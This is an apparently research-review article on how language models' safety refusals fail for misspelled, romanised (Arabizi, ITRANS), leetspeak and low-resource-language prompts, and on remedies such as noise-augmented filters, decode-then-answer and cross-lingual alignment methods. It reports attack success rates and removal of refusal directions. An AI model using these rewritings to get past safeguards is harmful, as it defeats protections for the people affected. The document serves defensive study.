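| Form of the request | In training? | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes | 5.3% | 4.1% |
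| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random symbols inserted | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard setting | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewording | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Training on a specific kind of noise helped with that kind. When Oblakov and colleagues trained an earlier version without the wrong-keyboard examples, it missed 62.6% of such harmful requests, compared with 35.7% when they were included. Results were mixed on forms not seen in training. Lower case caused no trouble, but capitals alone tripled the false alarms, and informal rewording led to the most misses.

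False alarms are the bigger worry for ordinary users. The filter flagged a quarter of the harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard setting, even though its training data included harmless examples of this mistake. Over six rounds of adding data, changes that helped the filter catch more of the altered harmful requests repeatedly made it flag more of the altered harmless ones, and changes that reduced false alarms made it miss more harmful requests. With only 0.6 billion parameters, the filter may be too small to improve on both. Across all the altered requests, it flagged 13% of the harmless ones and missed 13% of the harmful ones, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a filter 13 times its size, flagged 5% and missed 15%.

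For chat models, the closest test is the one by Li, Liu and Wu described earlier. Training on deliberately fragmented words restored some refusals, but it also made the models refuse harmless prompts more often. A developer who adds typos to safety data should therefore expect more over-refusal, and should measure it on harmless prompts with the same typos.

### Training with varied token splits

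Another remedy varies how the tokeniser splits a word without changing its spelling. In an older method called BPE-dropout, the tokeniser skips some of its merges at random during training. With the toy tokeniser described earlier, "design" would sometimes reach the model as "de · sign" or "de · si · gn", and the model would learn that these pieces mean the same as the whole word.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of cutting text into tokens. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on a word game about the letters inside words. After normal training it scored 94%, but it lost 29.8 points when they cut the test questions at random. A model trained on cuts drawn evenly from all possible cuts lost 0.6 points. When the researchers searched for the most damaging cuts, the normally trained model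 fell to 6.1% and the one trained on evenly drawn cuts fell to 69.6%.

These impressive gains came from a game about letters, where seeing words in pieces should help most. On six ordinary question sets, a larger Llama model with no special training lost only about 2 to 7 points when words were cut at random, so there was less to repair. The training adds no computation when the model is in use, though it may slightly weaken the model on normal text. In *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), BPE-dropout made a model 1.4% worse at predicting text with its usual tokens.

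Cutting a word in different places also can't reproduce most typos, because the letters and their order stay the same. "Desgin" swaps two letters of "design", and "dezain" contains letters that "design" lacks. The method makes small pieces more familiar to the model, which may help it read typos, but Steger and colleagues tested only question answering with correct spelling. They did not test whether a model trained this way refuses more harmful prompts or fewer harmless ones.

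### Correcting the spelling first

The third remedy is to repair the prompt before the model sees it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an input layer that removes stray characters, standardizes capitalization and corrects obvious typos, alongside filters that detect signs of an attack. This needs no retraining, and it would let a filter work on the kind of text it was built to handle.

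Zhu and colleagues found that correcting typing errors worked poorly on ordinary tasks. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to neighbouring-key errors on a reading test. It made results worse when letters were swapped, because it often chose a real but incorrect word. Letting the model rewrite its own prompt reduced accuracy on the reading test from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote the passage that the questions were about. A more careful corrector restored the right word 67% to 70% of the time, but 22% to 25% of its repairs were false.

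Refusal might require less accurate spelling correction, because a safety filter only has to recover enough of a prompt to recognise what the user wants, not every number and name. But a wrong correction can remove the one word that made a request harmful, or add an alarming word to a harmless request. Zhu and colleagues did not test either case, and there seems to be no published measurement of how spelling correction changes refusal and over-refusal together.

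A spelling corrector can flag many words as typos only because its dictionary lacks them. In an example from *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a corrector whose dictionary lacks "pan" changes it to "pen". An English corrector could turn the name Anil into "anvil", the Singlish particle "lah" into "lash", and the Hindi word "kal" (yesterday or tomorrow) into "kale". Such changes could remove both the patient's name and the date from a Hinglish message about a hospital appointment. A phonetic spelling such as "dezain" might also be too far from "design" for the corrector to fix.

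Sperduti and Moreo add that even English has no single standard, since "labor" and "labour" are both correct, and that normalising text can erase dialect. A developer who corrects every prompt would therefore most harm the people whose writing already differs most from the training data.

It would be safer to give the model the original prompt and have the filter check both the original and the corrected version. However, checking both can block more harmless prompts. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts in each version, and the system blocks a prompt when either version is flagged, it will block between 5% and 10% of harmless prompts, depending on how often the filter flags both versions of the same prompt.

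## Arabic and Hindi typed in Latin letters

A model that stops refusing a harmful request may still not help with it. In the Hindi-English tests, most replies addressed the altered question. In *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026), ten open models refused an average of 93.2% of harmful requests in Arabic script and 25.4% of the same requests in Latin letters (Arabizi). Most of the replies that replaced refusals, however, were about another subject.

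The drop in refusals suggests that safety collapsed, but the number of harmful answers barely changed. Deciding which measure better reflects safety requires knowing why the refusals disappeared.

### Two explanations for a lost refusal

One explanation is that nearly all the refusal examples in training use each language's standard script, so a request in Latin letters may not trigger a refusal even if the model understands it. This applies the 2023 idea of "mismatched generalisation" to writing systems. The remedy would be to add Arabizi and romanised Hindi to the safety training.

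The other explanation is that the model does not understand the text. It then doesn't recognise a request it should refuse, and it writes something unrelated or garbled. Training it to refuse harmful Arabizi would achieve little until it could read Arabizi.

Models can also fail to understand prompts in standard scripts. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested models that take images and text, including PALO, which learned most of its languages late, from translated instructions. PALO and a similar model gave unsafe answers to 24% to 33% of harmful text questions in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it seldom refused in those languages. Instead, it repeated filler or described pictures that didn't exist, which Malik and colleagues call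 "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data at every stage of training, showed the opposite pattern, with 3% unsafe answers in English and 16% in Bengali.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly because an irrelevant reply can't also be a successful attack. But of the seven models with attack success rates under 35%, four gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. Ten leading global models gave almost no irrelevant replies.

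In both studies, misunderstanding made models look safer than they were. It can also make them look less safe, if researchers count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) counted this way and reported a 99% success rate for romanised Hindi against Llama-3.1-8B. They first removed incoherent replies, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so fluent text on another subject passed.

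In Bin Safi's tests, the same Llama model refused 9% of harmful requests in a romanised form of Hindi. *Minionese* counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which would make the attack success rate 91%. But only 4.5% of the replies contained specific, usable harmful content.

### Whether the refusal mechanism depends on the language

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found evidence that models don't have a separate refusal mechanism for each script. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average hidden state over harmless prompts from its average over harmful ones. Removing this direction from the hidden states makes a model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

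Wang and colleagues found that a direction computed from English prompts greatly reduced refusals in the other languages they tested, and that directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked. They attribute the remaining gap between languages to hidden states that separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, think that weak separation is not the main problem. In their three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. They gave every prompt a score,

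score = h · v

where h is the hidden state and v is the direction from harmless to harmful prompts, computed from high-resource languages. The score still separated the two kinds of prompt well in low-resource languages, but harmful prompts scored lower than they did elsewhere. Suppose that harmful prompts score 8 in English and harmless ones 2, and that the model refuses anything above 6. If the scores in Swahili are 5 and 1, the model still represents the difference but refuses neither.

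Aziz and colleagues corrected for this shift with a small classifier, calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The method adds the direction when the classifier flags a prompt and removes it otherwise. Refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, with a fairly small increase in refusal of harmless ones, from about 10% to 12.7%. But they scored only whether a model refused, so some harmful prompts counted as not refused may have received off-topic replies. They also did not test Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters.

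Both papers' results point to one shared mechanism that sometimes receives too weak a signal, which doesn't quite fit the view Bin Safi cites them for, that safety is tied to the script. Ifebi and colleagues also conclude that there is a shared mechanism with a sometimes weak signal for ordinary translations, and add that romanisation destroys the signal before it reaches the mechanism. But their main measurements of hidden states use ordinary translations, so they offer little direct evidence about romanised text.

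### Three ways of rewriting a request

Bin Safi took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, and prepared each in three pairs of written forms: Arabic script and Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and in a Latin scheme called ITRANS, and English and Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("g4rd3n"). The ten models belong to the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

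Each pair helps to rule out a different cause. A model might fail on Arabizi because its training data contained too little of it. ITRANS follows fixed rules, so a model could convert it back to Devanagari even if its training data contained little romanised Hindi. A failure on Leetspeak can't come from poor proficiency in the language, because the text is English.

People don't normally type Hindi in ITRANS, which uses capital letters to mark differences between sounds. In ITRANS, "in the eighth month" is "AThaveM mahIne meM", but most people would type something like "aathve mahine me". Arabizi, the other romanised form, is everyday writing, but the Arabic was machine-translated before a person romanised it by hand and a native speaker checked it. Machine translation tends to produce formal Arabic, whereas people mostly use Arabizi for dialect.

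A judge model, Gemini-2.5-flash, sorted the 12,000 responses into four groups. The averages over the ten models were:

| Written form | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| ITRANS | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
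| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Another judge model checked the 548 on-topic responses and found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of them, or 1.0% of all 12,000 responses. Half of the 12,000 were responses to requests in ordinary script, and the figures for individual models imply that these accounted for 66 of the 116, with the other 50 coming from rewritten requests. So rewriting removed most of the refusals without making harmful content more common.

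This is strong evidence against the idea that these models read Arabizi fluently but have not learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. If that were true, harmful answers should have replaced the refusals.

### How reliable the harm figures are

Bin Safi cut off responses after 96 tokens, which is enough to recognise a refusal but often too short for detailed instructions. In a second run with a limit of 256 tokens, 11 of 750 responses to rewritten requests (1.5%) contained specific harmful content, compared with about 0.6% for the same five models at the shorter limit. The shorter limit therefore probably hid some harmful content, though the rate remained low. The second run left out Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had produced the most harmful content in Arabizi and ITRANS respectively.

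The labels are another source of error. A second judge model also labelled a sample of responses for whether they engaged with the request. It agreed with Gemini in 95% of cases for Arabic script but only 77% for Arabizi. However, Gemini agreed well with a native speaker on Arabizi, which makes its labels more credible. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) also reports lower agreement between judges on Arabizi.

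Automatic judges can flag safe answers as harmful even in standard Arabic. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, repeated an earlier safety evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge. People who checked a sample of the outputs found a high rate of false alarms. The developers then changed one of the judge's questions, and they doubt the earlier finding that models are much less safe in Arabic than in English.

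### Recognising a request without refusing it

A refusal is a sign that the model understood the request, so Bin Safi needed tests of understanding that gave the model no chance to refuse. Otherwise, refusals would have counted both as evidence of understanding and as the outcome being measured.

In the main test, the model must choose the meaning of a rewritten request from four options, labelled A to D. The wrong options are real requests with similar wording and length, so recognising a single word is usually not enough. Bin Safi takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without having it write anything. Each question appears four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, because small models often favour a particular letter.

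As a check, Bin Safi also included an exact copy of the text among the options. Bin Safi discarded the results for six of the 18 combinations of model and script because the model could not reliably pick the copy. In the other 12, the models identified between 42% and 97.5% of the meanings, always at least 22 percentage points more than the share of requests they either answered or refused.

In the other test, the model rewrites the request in the language's native script, and its output is compared letter by letter with the correct text. For ITRANS, five of six models produced Devanagari that was at least 50% similar to the correct text on over 97% of requests. That threshold is lenient, but most of these models averaged 85% similarity or higher.

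Qwen3-4B shows the gap between understanding and refusal most clearly. It identified 78.5% of the Arabizi requests but refused only 5%, compared with 94% in Arabic script. Some of its correct choices must have been luck. If it knows the answer for a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, then

0.785 = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

so k is about 0.71. The Arabic options may also have helped, since Arabizi and Arabic script share sounds that a model could match without understanding them. With the options in English, Qwen3-4B scored 56.5%, which makes k about 0.42. Even this lower estimate is eight times its refusal rate.

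Even when models identified a request, they usually didn't refuse it. Across the 12 valid combinations, they refused 18% of the requests they had identified and 8% of the others. Bin Safi concludes that the models can recover the meaning when asked but don't use it when they respond freely.

That conclusion is convincing for ITRANS, which most of the models could also convert to Devanagari. The evidence is weaker for Arabizi, because the models only had to choose among four meanings, which is easier than working out the meaning without options.

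### Differences between models

Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, far above the average. It also had the highest rates of on-topic responses (14%) and responses with specific harmful content (4%). A model that reads Arabizi better evidently recognises more of the requests it should refuse, but it can also answer more of them. Bin Safi accepts that safety training in more scripts would help models at this level.

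Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, refused 59% of the ITRANS requests, although only 22.5% of its attempts to convert them to Devanagari came even halfway to the correct text. It may have been refusing text that looked strange. Bin Safi reports that the models that engaged most with harmless Arabizi also refused harmful Arabizi most often (a correlation of 0.96), and takes this as a sign that refusal depends on reading ability. But "engaging" includes refusing, so a model that wrongly refused harmless Arabizi would score high on both measures. The paper's tables don't separate these refusals from useful answers.

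When models do refuse Arabizi requests, they seem to rely on the same mechanism as in Arabic. Bin Safi removed the Arabic refusal direction from three Gemma models as they responded to Arabizi requests, which turned between 45% and 100% of their refusals into compliance. Removing a random direction had no effect. For Leetspeak, removing the English refusal direction reversed fewer refusals, 29% of Gemma-2-9B's and at most 2% of Llama-3.2-3B's. Some refusals of rewritten text must therefore depend on something other than these directions.

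Bin Safi did not test much larger models, which may behave differently. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects and found unsafe answers in 0.2% to 4.6% of cases. Dialect alone evidently doesn't defeat current assistants' safeguards, but the prompts weren't in Arabizi, and the judge agreed with a human annotator only 77.7% of the time.

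### Decoding the request before answering it

If a model can recover a request's meaning but doesn't use it, making the model write the meaning down first should make it refuse again. Bin Safi tested this with five models and 50 requests in each written form. In the first turn, the model converted the rewritten request into native script. In the second, it received its own conversion as the request and responded. Each model also received the correct native-script text, to show how often it would refuse if its conversion were perfect.

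Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The best result was for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, where refusal went from 34% to 86%. With the correct Devanagari text it was 100%, so decoding closed (86 − 34) / (100 − 34), or 79%, of the gap. Averaging over the five models for each form gives a less impressive picture:

| Rewritten form | Refused as written | Refused after decoding | Refused in native script | Similarity of decoding to correct text |
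|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% | 0.85–0.92 |
| Leetspeak | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% | 0.54–0.97 |
| Arabizi | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% | 0.45–0.80 |

The method doubled the number of refusals for a scheme that few people type. For Arabizi, the number changed by only seven in 250 responses, which could easily be chance.

Decoding quality explains much of this pattern. Models tended to close more of the gap when their decoding matched the correct text more closely (a correlation of 0.62). Llama-3.2-3B decoded Leetspeak badly, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%.

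Some decoding errors are unavoidable in Arabizi, given its variable and ambiguous spelling. ITRANS avoids this problem because it has fixed rules.

Qwen3-4B's result also weakens Bin Safi's account of Arabizi. In this smaller test, the model refused 6% of the requests in Arabizi, none after decoding them into Arabic itself, and 94% when given the correct Arabic. If it had recovered the meaning of most requests, its own Arabic versions should have triggered at least some refusals. It probably understood enough to choose among four options but not enough to reconstruct the request. The explanation that models don't understand the text is therefore at least partly right for Arabizi.

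A decoding error can also prevent harm, because a model that turns a harmful word into a harmless one then answers a harmless question. After decoding Arabizi, no model gave specific harmful content in more than 2% of its responses. But protection that depends on decoding errors should weaken as models improve.

Decode-then-answer needs no retraining, but the model has to generate two responses, which takes more compute and time. Bin Safi doesn't report how much more.

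The larger gap in the evidence is how the method affects harmless requests. The study's data includes 200 harmless requests in each written form, but Bin Safi reports no test of the method on them. A person who asks in Arabizi about a child's medicine could get an answer to a different question if the model misreads one word. The answer could also come in a different script from the one they used. Testing the method on harmless requests would also show whether decoding makes wrongful refusals more common.

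Other methods use the original and converted versions of a text together. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) describes a machine translation comparison in which joining the two versions into one input helped very little. Running the same model on each version separately and averaging its predictions worked better. Averaging might make a single decoding error less damaging to refusal, but it would require running the model more than once.

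### How models handle two scripts internally

To study how models keep a language's two scripts apart, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, gave several open models the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script and in Latin letters, and compared the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for the two versions became less similar in the later layers, where a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly.

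The researchers could also change the script of a reply by adding the average difference between the hidden states of the two versions while the model was writing. In one example, the model then answered a Hindi question about time management, written in Devanagari, in Hindi with Latin letters. The meaning was largely preserved, so the model must represent script and meaning at least partly separately.

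Five late-layer attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, had an especially strong effect on the script of Llama-3.1-8B's replies. The researchers gave the model romanised Hindi prompts but replaced the output of these heads with their output for the Devanagari versions. When they did this at every step, all the replies were in Devanagari. No similarly small group of heads controlled Latin output, which seems to come from many parts of the model at once.

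Latin letters also appeared inside the models when neither the input nor the output used them. When models converted Malayalam words into scripts such as Devanagari or Greek, romanised pieces of the word often appeared in upper layers before the final script did. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script has a privileged position inside these models.

Even so, Bin Safi's results show that Arabizi isn't easy for them. The two findings are compatible, because being able to produce Latin letters doesn't help much with spellings that vary from writer to writer. The late separation of scripts also fits the Hindi-English study, in which probes trained on English stopped working in the later layers. Refusal could plausibly fail in those layers when a model has understood the text, but Gurgurov and colleagues did not test refusal, so this remains a guess.

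### Why the Hindi-English answers stayed relevant

Aswal and Jaiswal found that 95% of Llama-3-8B's non-refusals addressed the question when the prompt mixed Hindi and English, with some words spelt by sound. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B on Bin Safi's ITRANS requests gives about 28%. The models are closely related and both kinds of prompt contain Hindi in Latin letters, so the difference probably comes from the prompts or the scoring.

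The most likely cause is the share of familiar words. Aswal and Jaiswal's prompts keep many English words, respell only a few, and write the Hindi roughly as people type it. A model can often tell what a prompt is about from the English words alone. Bin Safi's requests are fully translated, and their ITRANS spellings would look odd even to many Hindi speakers.

Evidence from ordinary tasks partly supports this. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found no consistent difference in understanding between native script and Latin letters for questions that mix English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) found that models translated Urdu less accurately from Latin letters than from its own script. The English words in mixed questions may therefore offset some of the difficulty of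 romanised text.

*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), however, found that models classifying hate speech and emotion were most consistent on romanised Urdu, whether or not it was mixed with English. The paper used only one dataset for each condition, and the mixed one was labelled for emotion instead of harm. Consistent classification also doesn't show that a model could have answered a request written the same way.

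The prompts were also framed differently. Aswal and Jaiswal's hypothetical scenarios give the model more text to infer the topic from than AdvBench's short, direct instructions do. Scoring may explain some of the gap too, because the studies used different judge models with different instructions, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 28% versus 95%. The difference between Hindi and Arabic cannot be the main cause, because responses went off topic in ITRANS almost as often as in Arabizi.

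One experiment could separate these causes. Hindi speakers would type Bin Safi's 200 Hindi requests the way they normally write, once in Hindi only and once with the usual English words mixed in. Each version would have a direct and a hypothetical form. The same models would answer all four versions and the ITRANS originals, and one judge would apply Bin Safi's four labels and the check for specific harm. Matched harmless requests would show whether the models can help people who write this way.

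If ordinary spelling alone made the responses relevant, the ITRANS spelling had made them irrelevant, and Bin Safi's Hindi results are weak evidence about real users. If responses became more relevant only when prompts included English words, familiar vocabulary would be the better explanation. In either case, the next step would be to check whether refusals return as the models understand more. If they did, better comprehension would be enough to restore safety. If the models instead gave specific harmful answers more often, they would need safety training in romanised Hindi.

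## Carrying English refusals into other languages

A model may understand a harmful request in Swahili well enough to answer it, yet refuse the same request only when it is in English. Developers could train the model on Swahili refusals, but four methods from 2026 try to avoid writing them by linking the Swahili prompt to the refusal the model already gives in English. All four use text only, and their results come from open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

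### What English training leaves undone

The simplest approach is to train a model to refuse in English and hope that it also refuses in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with RefusEU. They disabled the models' refusal mechanism, so that any later refusals had to come from the new training. They then ran DPO on 2,889 English pairs, on a balanced set in all 12 languages, and on several selections in between. NASK, a Polish research institute that hosts the project's page, reports that English-only training left notably higher attack success rates in low-resource languages, especially in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The balanced set gave the lowest average attack success rate.

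Larger models don't necessarily transfer English safety training to other languages better than smaller ones. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with DPO on English pairs and measured the share of safe responses in ten languages. The average rose by 16 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 3-billion one and 7 for the 7-billion one.

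Adding a few well-resourced languages doesn't close the gap either. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B in English, Chinese and Korean. On the MultiJail prompts, the model then gave unsafe answers 1% of the time in English and 38% in Swahili. The average over ten languages was 7.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem in Swahili.

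An earlier remedy, *MPO*, uses a model's behaviour in a dominant language, such as English, as the target for its other languages. It measures the "reward gap", or how strongly the model favours a safe response over an unsafe one, and trains the model until the gap in each language matches the gap in the dominant language. This requires a safe and an unsafe response in every language. Qin and colleagues, who developed one of the newer methods, put the cost of generating such pairs for their own training prompts at about $1,200 in GPT-4o fees. That is cheap, so the greater saving from avoiding the pairs is probably the time fluent readers would spend checking them.

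### The model's English behaviour as the target

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents multilingual self-distillation (MSD), a method that needs no written responses in any language. MSD runs the same model with two inputs. The "student" receives only a harmful prompt in, for example, Bengali. The "teacher" receives the same prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The extra input makes the teacher more likely to refuse, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

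At each position in a response, both produce probabilities for the next token, v. The training loss is a weighted average, over all positions, of

D = Σ p_student(v) × log( p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) )

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in the Hindi-English repair, but with the teacher's and student's probabilities swapped. Suppose the teacher gives 0.99 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.01 to one that begins an answer, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. D is then 2.62, compared with 1.14 in the original order. MSD's order heavily penalises a student that favours a token the teacher almost rules out. It also worked slightly better in Qin and colleagues' tests.

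MSD has two forms. In the on-policy form, the student writes the response and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token, so training addresses mistakes the student makes. In the off-policy form, the student learns to reproduce responses the teacher writes. Qin and colleagues keep the teacher frozen in both forms. When they instead gradually updated it with the student's changes, the fastest update setting raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 21.7% before any training to 35.5%.

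A few tokens, such as "I cannot", largely decide whether a response is a refusal. MSD therefore gives each position a weight:

w = w_teacher × w_student

w_teacher = 1 − (entropy of the teacher's 32 most probable tokens) / log 32

w_student = 1 − p_student( the teacher's most probable token )

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, so w_teacher is high when the teacher puts most of its probability on one token. The other factor is high when the student gives that token little probability. In an invented example, the teacher gives 0.97 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.03 to another token, while the student gives the refusal token 0.2. The weight is 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.77. At a filler word where the teacher and student both spread their probability evenly over the same eight tokens, the weight is 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.35. If both give one token nearly all their probability, the weight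 is close to zero. MSD then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

Qin and colleagues trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in those four languages and six others, including Swahili and Javanese. Their attack success rate counts unsafe replies and also "invalid" ones, which are irrelevant or not proper sentences. These are results on MultiJail:

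| Training | Llama-3-8B, ten languages | Swahili | Javanese | Qwen3-8B, ten languages | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 69.5% | 39.4% | 21.7% | 94.9% | 19.7% |
| SFT | 8.5% | 50.8% | 6.4% | 17.1% | 96.2% | 35.9% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 19.5% | 94.9% | 23.2% |
| MSD, off-policy | 2.9% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 63.8% | 17.5% |
| MSD, on-policy | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 67.6% | 16.8% |

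The Swahili result for Llama is impressive, since Swahili was not in the training data and both SFT and DPO left more than half of the prompts without a safe answer. Qwen3-8B did much worse. After off-policy training, it failed on 63.8% of Swahili prompts, giving invalid replies to 57.1% and unsafe replies to 6.7%. According to Qin and colleagues, the model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write a proper answer in Swahili. If invalid replies also made up most of the 94.9% failure rate before training, then part of the improvement is in the model's Swahili rather than its safety.

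Javanese is the clearer safety failure. Its rate on Qwen3-8B barely fell, and most of the remaining 17% must be unsafe answers, because Qin and colleagues report negligible invalid replies outside Swahili. On Llama, the off-policy form did worse than plain SFT in Javanese.

The comparison also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen3-8B's average rates on a second test set were 6.5% and 7.6% with the two forms of MSD and 9.1% with SDRRL, an older method that trains on translations of the model's own English answers. When GPT-5.5 judged the same responses, the rates were 4.8% and 4.2% with MSD and 4.6% with SDRRL. MSD kept a large advantage over SFT and DPO with both judges, but MSD may not be better than SDRRL on this model.

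Llama-3-8B kept its general ability after on-policy training, scoring 48.2% on a multilingual knowledge test both before and after, compared with 41.5% after DPO and 17.7% after SFT. The large drop after SFT suggests a poor training set more than a fault in SFT itself, since every prompt came from a safety benchmark. Developers would normally mix in ordinary questions, so SFT and DPO could probably do better.

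The English version of the prompt and the instruction to reason in English are both necessary. With only the English version, Llama's attack success rate was 7.0% and its knowledge score fell to 30.3%. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead was worse, with an attack success rate of 11.6% and a knowledge score of 18.6%. The weights matter less, since removing them raised Llama's on-policy attack success rate from 2.0% to 3.3%.

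### Pulling translations towards the same direction

Bu and colleagues propose multilingual consistency training (MLC), which combines ordinary English safety training, such as SFT or DPO, with a second loss on hidden states. This second loss needs only translations of the prompts.

For each prompt, the method takes the hidden state at the last token of every language version, passes it through a small learned projection and scales the result to length 1. It places these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These describe how much the columns spread along a set of perpendicular directions, with the largest first. If all the columns point the same way, σ₁ is the only one above zero. The loss is

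L_consistency = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

where τ controls how sharply the loss favours the largest value. The model minimises L_English + λ × L_consistency, and λ sets the balance between the two.

With only two languages, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the non-negative cosine of the angle between the vectors. With τ at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 when the vectors are at right angles to 0.34 when c is 0.8 and 0.22 when they point in the same direction. Training therefore turns the Swahili and English vectors towards each other while DPO teaches the model to refuse in English.

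Bu and colleagues used 2,835 English preference pairs and had GPT-4o translate the prompts into nine languages. On 180 test prompts, the shares of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | English | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Ten-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| English DPO | 99.4% | 7.2% | 30.0% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| English DPO with MLC | 99.4% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 95.9% |

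Pashto had the worst result, but it would have been a good one for any language before training. MLC improved on DPO by a large margin in every low-resource language. It also improved on SFT, though by less, which makes sense because MLC can only transfer what the model learned from English training.

All ten languages in the table's average were in the training data. Bu and colleagues also used MultiJail to test five languages that were not: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. The attack success rate in these languages was 3.6% with English DPO and 0.5% with MLC. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because even the untrained model failed on only 8% of the prompts. They did not test a held-out language in which the model started out as badly as it did in Kurdish.

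The Hindi-English repair seems to contradict this success, because it also made hidden states similar but left most of the unsafe answers. MLC may do better because it trains English refusal at the same time and because, by default, it uses the last layer, where the model turns the hidden state at the end of the prompt directly into probabilities for the first token of its reply. Similar hidden states at that point should produce similar openings, and the opening largely determines whether the model refuses.

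Applying the loss at the last layer lowered Qwen's average on a multilingual knowledge test from 55.2% to 52.7%, although its English score hardly changed. Applying it in the middle-to-late layers raised multilingual scores but improved safety less. Gemma-2-9B didn't show this trade-off, and its multilingual average rose from 49.3% to 54.6%.

The loss has a weakness that these tests would not reveal. It rewards the model for representing translations of the same prompt alike, but does not penalise it for giving different prompts similar representations. The model could therefore lower the loss by moving its representations of all Kurdish prompts, harmful and harmless, towards the direction that leads to refusal. English DPO limits this only indirectly, and the preferred response in its training pairs is always the safe one. Measuring the refusal rate on harmless Kurdish prompts would show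 whether this happened.

### Training from a layer organised by meaning

LASA starts from the observation that hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B cluster by the prompt's language in the early and late layers, but by its meaning around the middle. Yang and colleagues call the layer where meaning most outweighs language the "semantic bottleneck".

They find it with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fall into groups:

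s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a prompt's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Suppose that at some layer a Swahili prompt is 1 unit from its own translations and 4 units from the nearest prompts with another meaning. Its score when grouped by meaning is 3/4 = 0.75. If it is 4.5 units from other Swahili prompts and 4 units from prompts in the nearest other language, its score when grouped by language is −0.11. The difference between the two scores is 0.86. The bottleneck is the layer where this difference, averaged over all prompts, is largest. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was between 43% and 68% of the way through the layers in all seven models tested.

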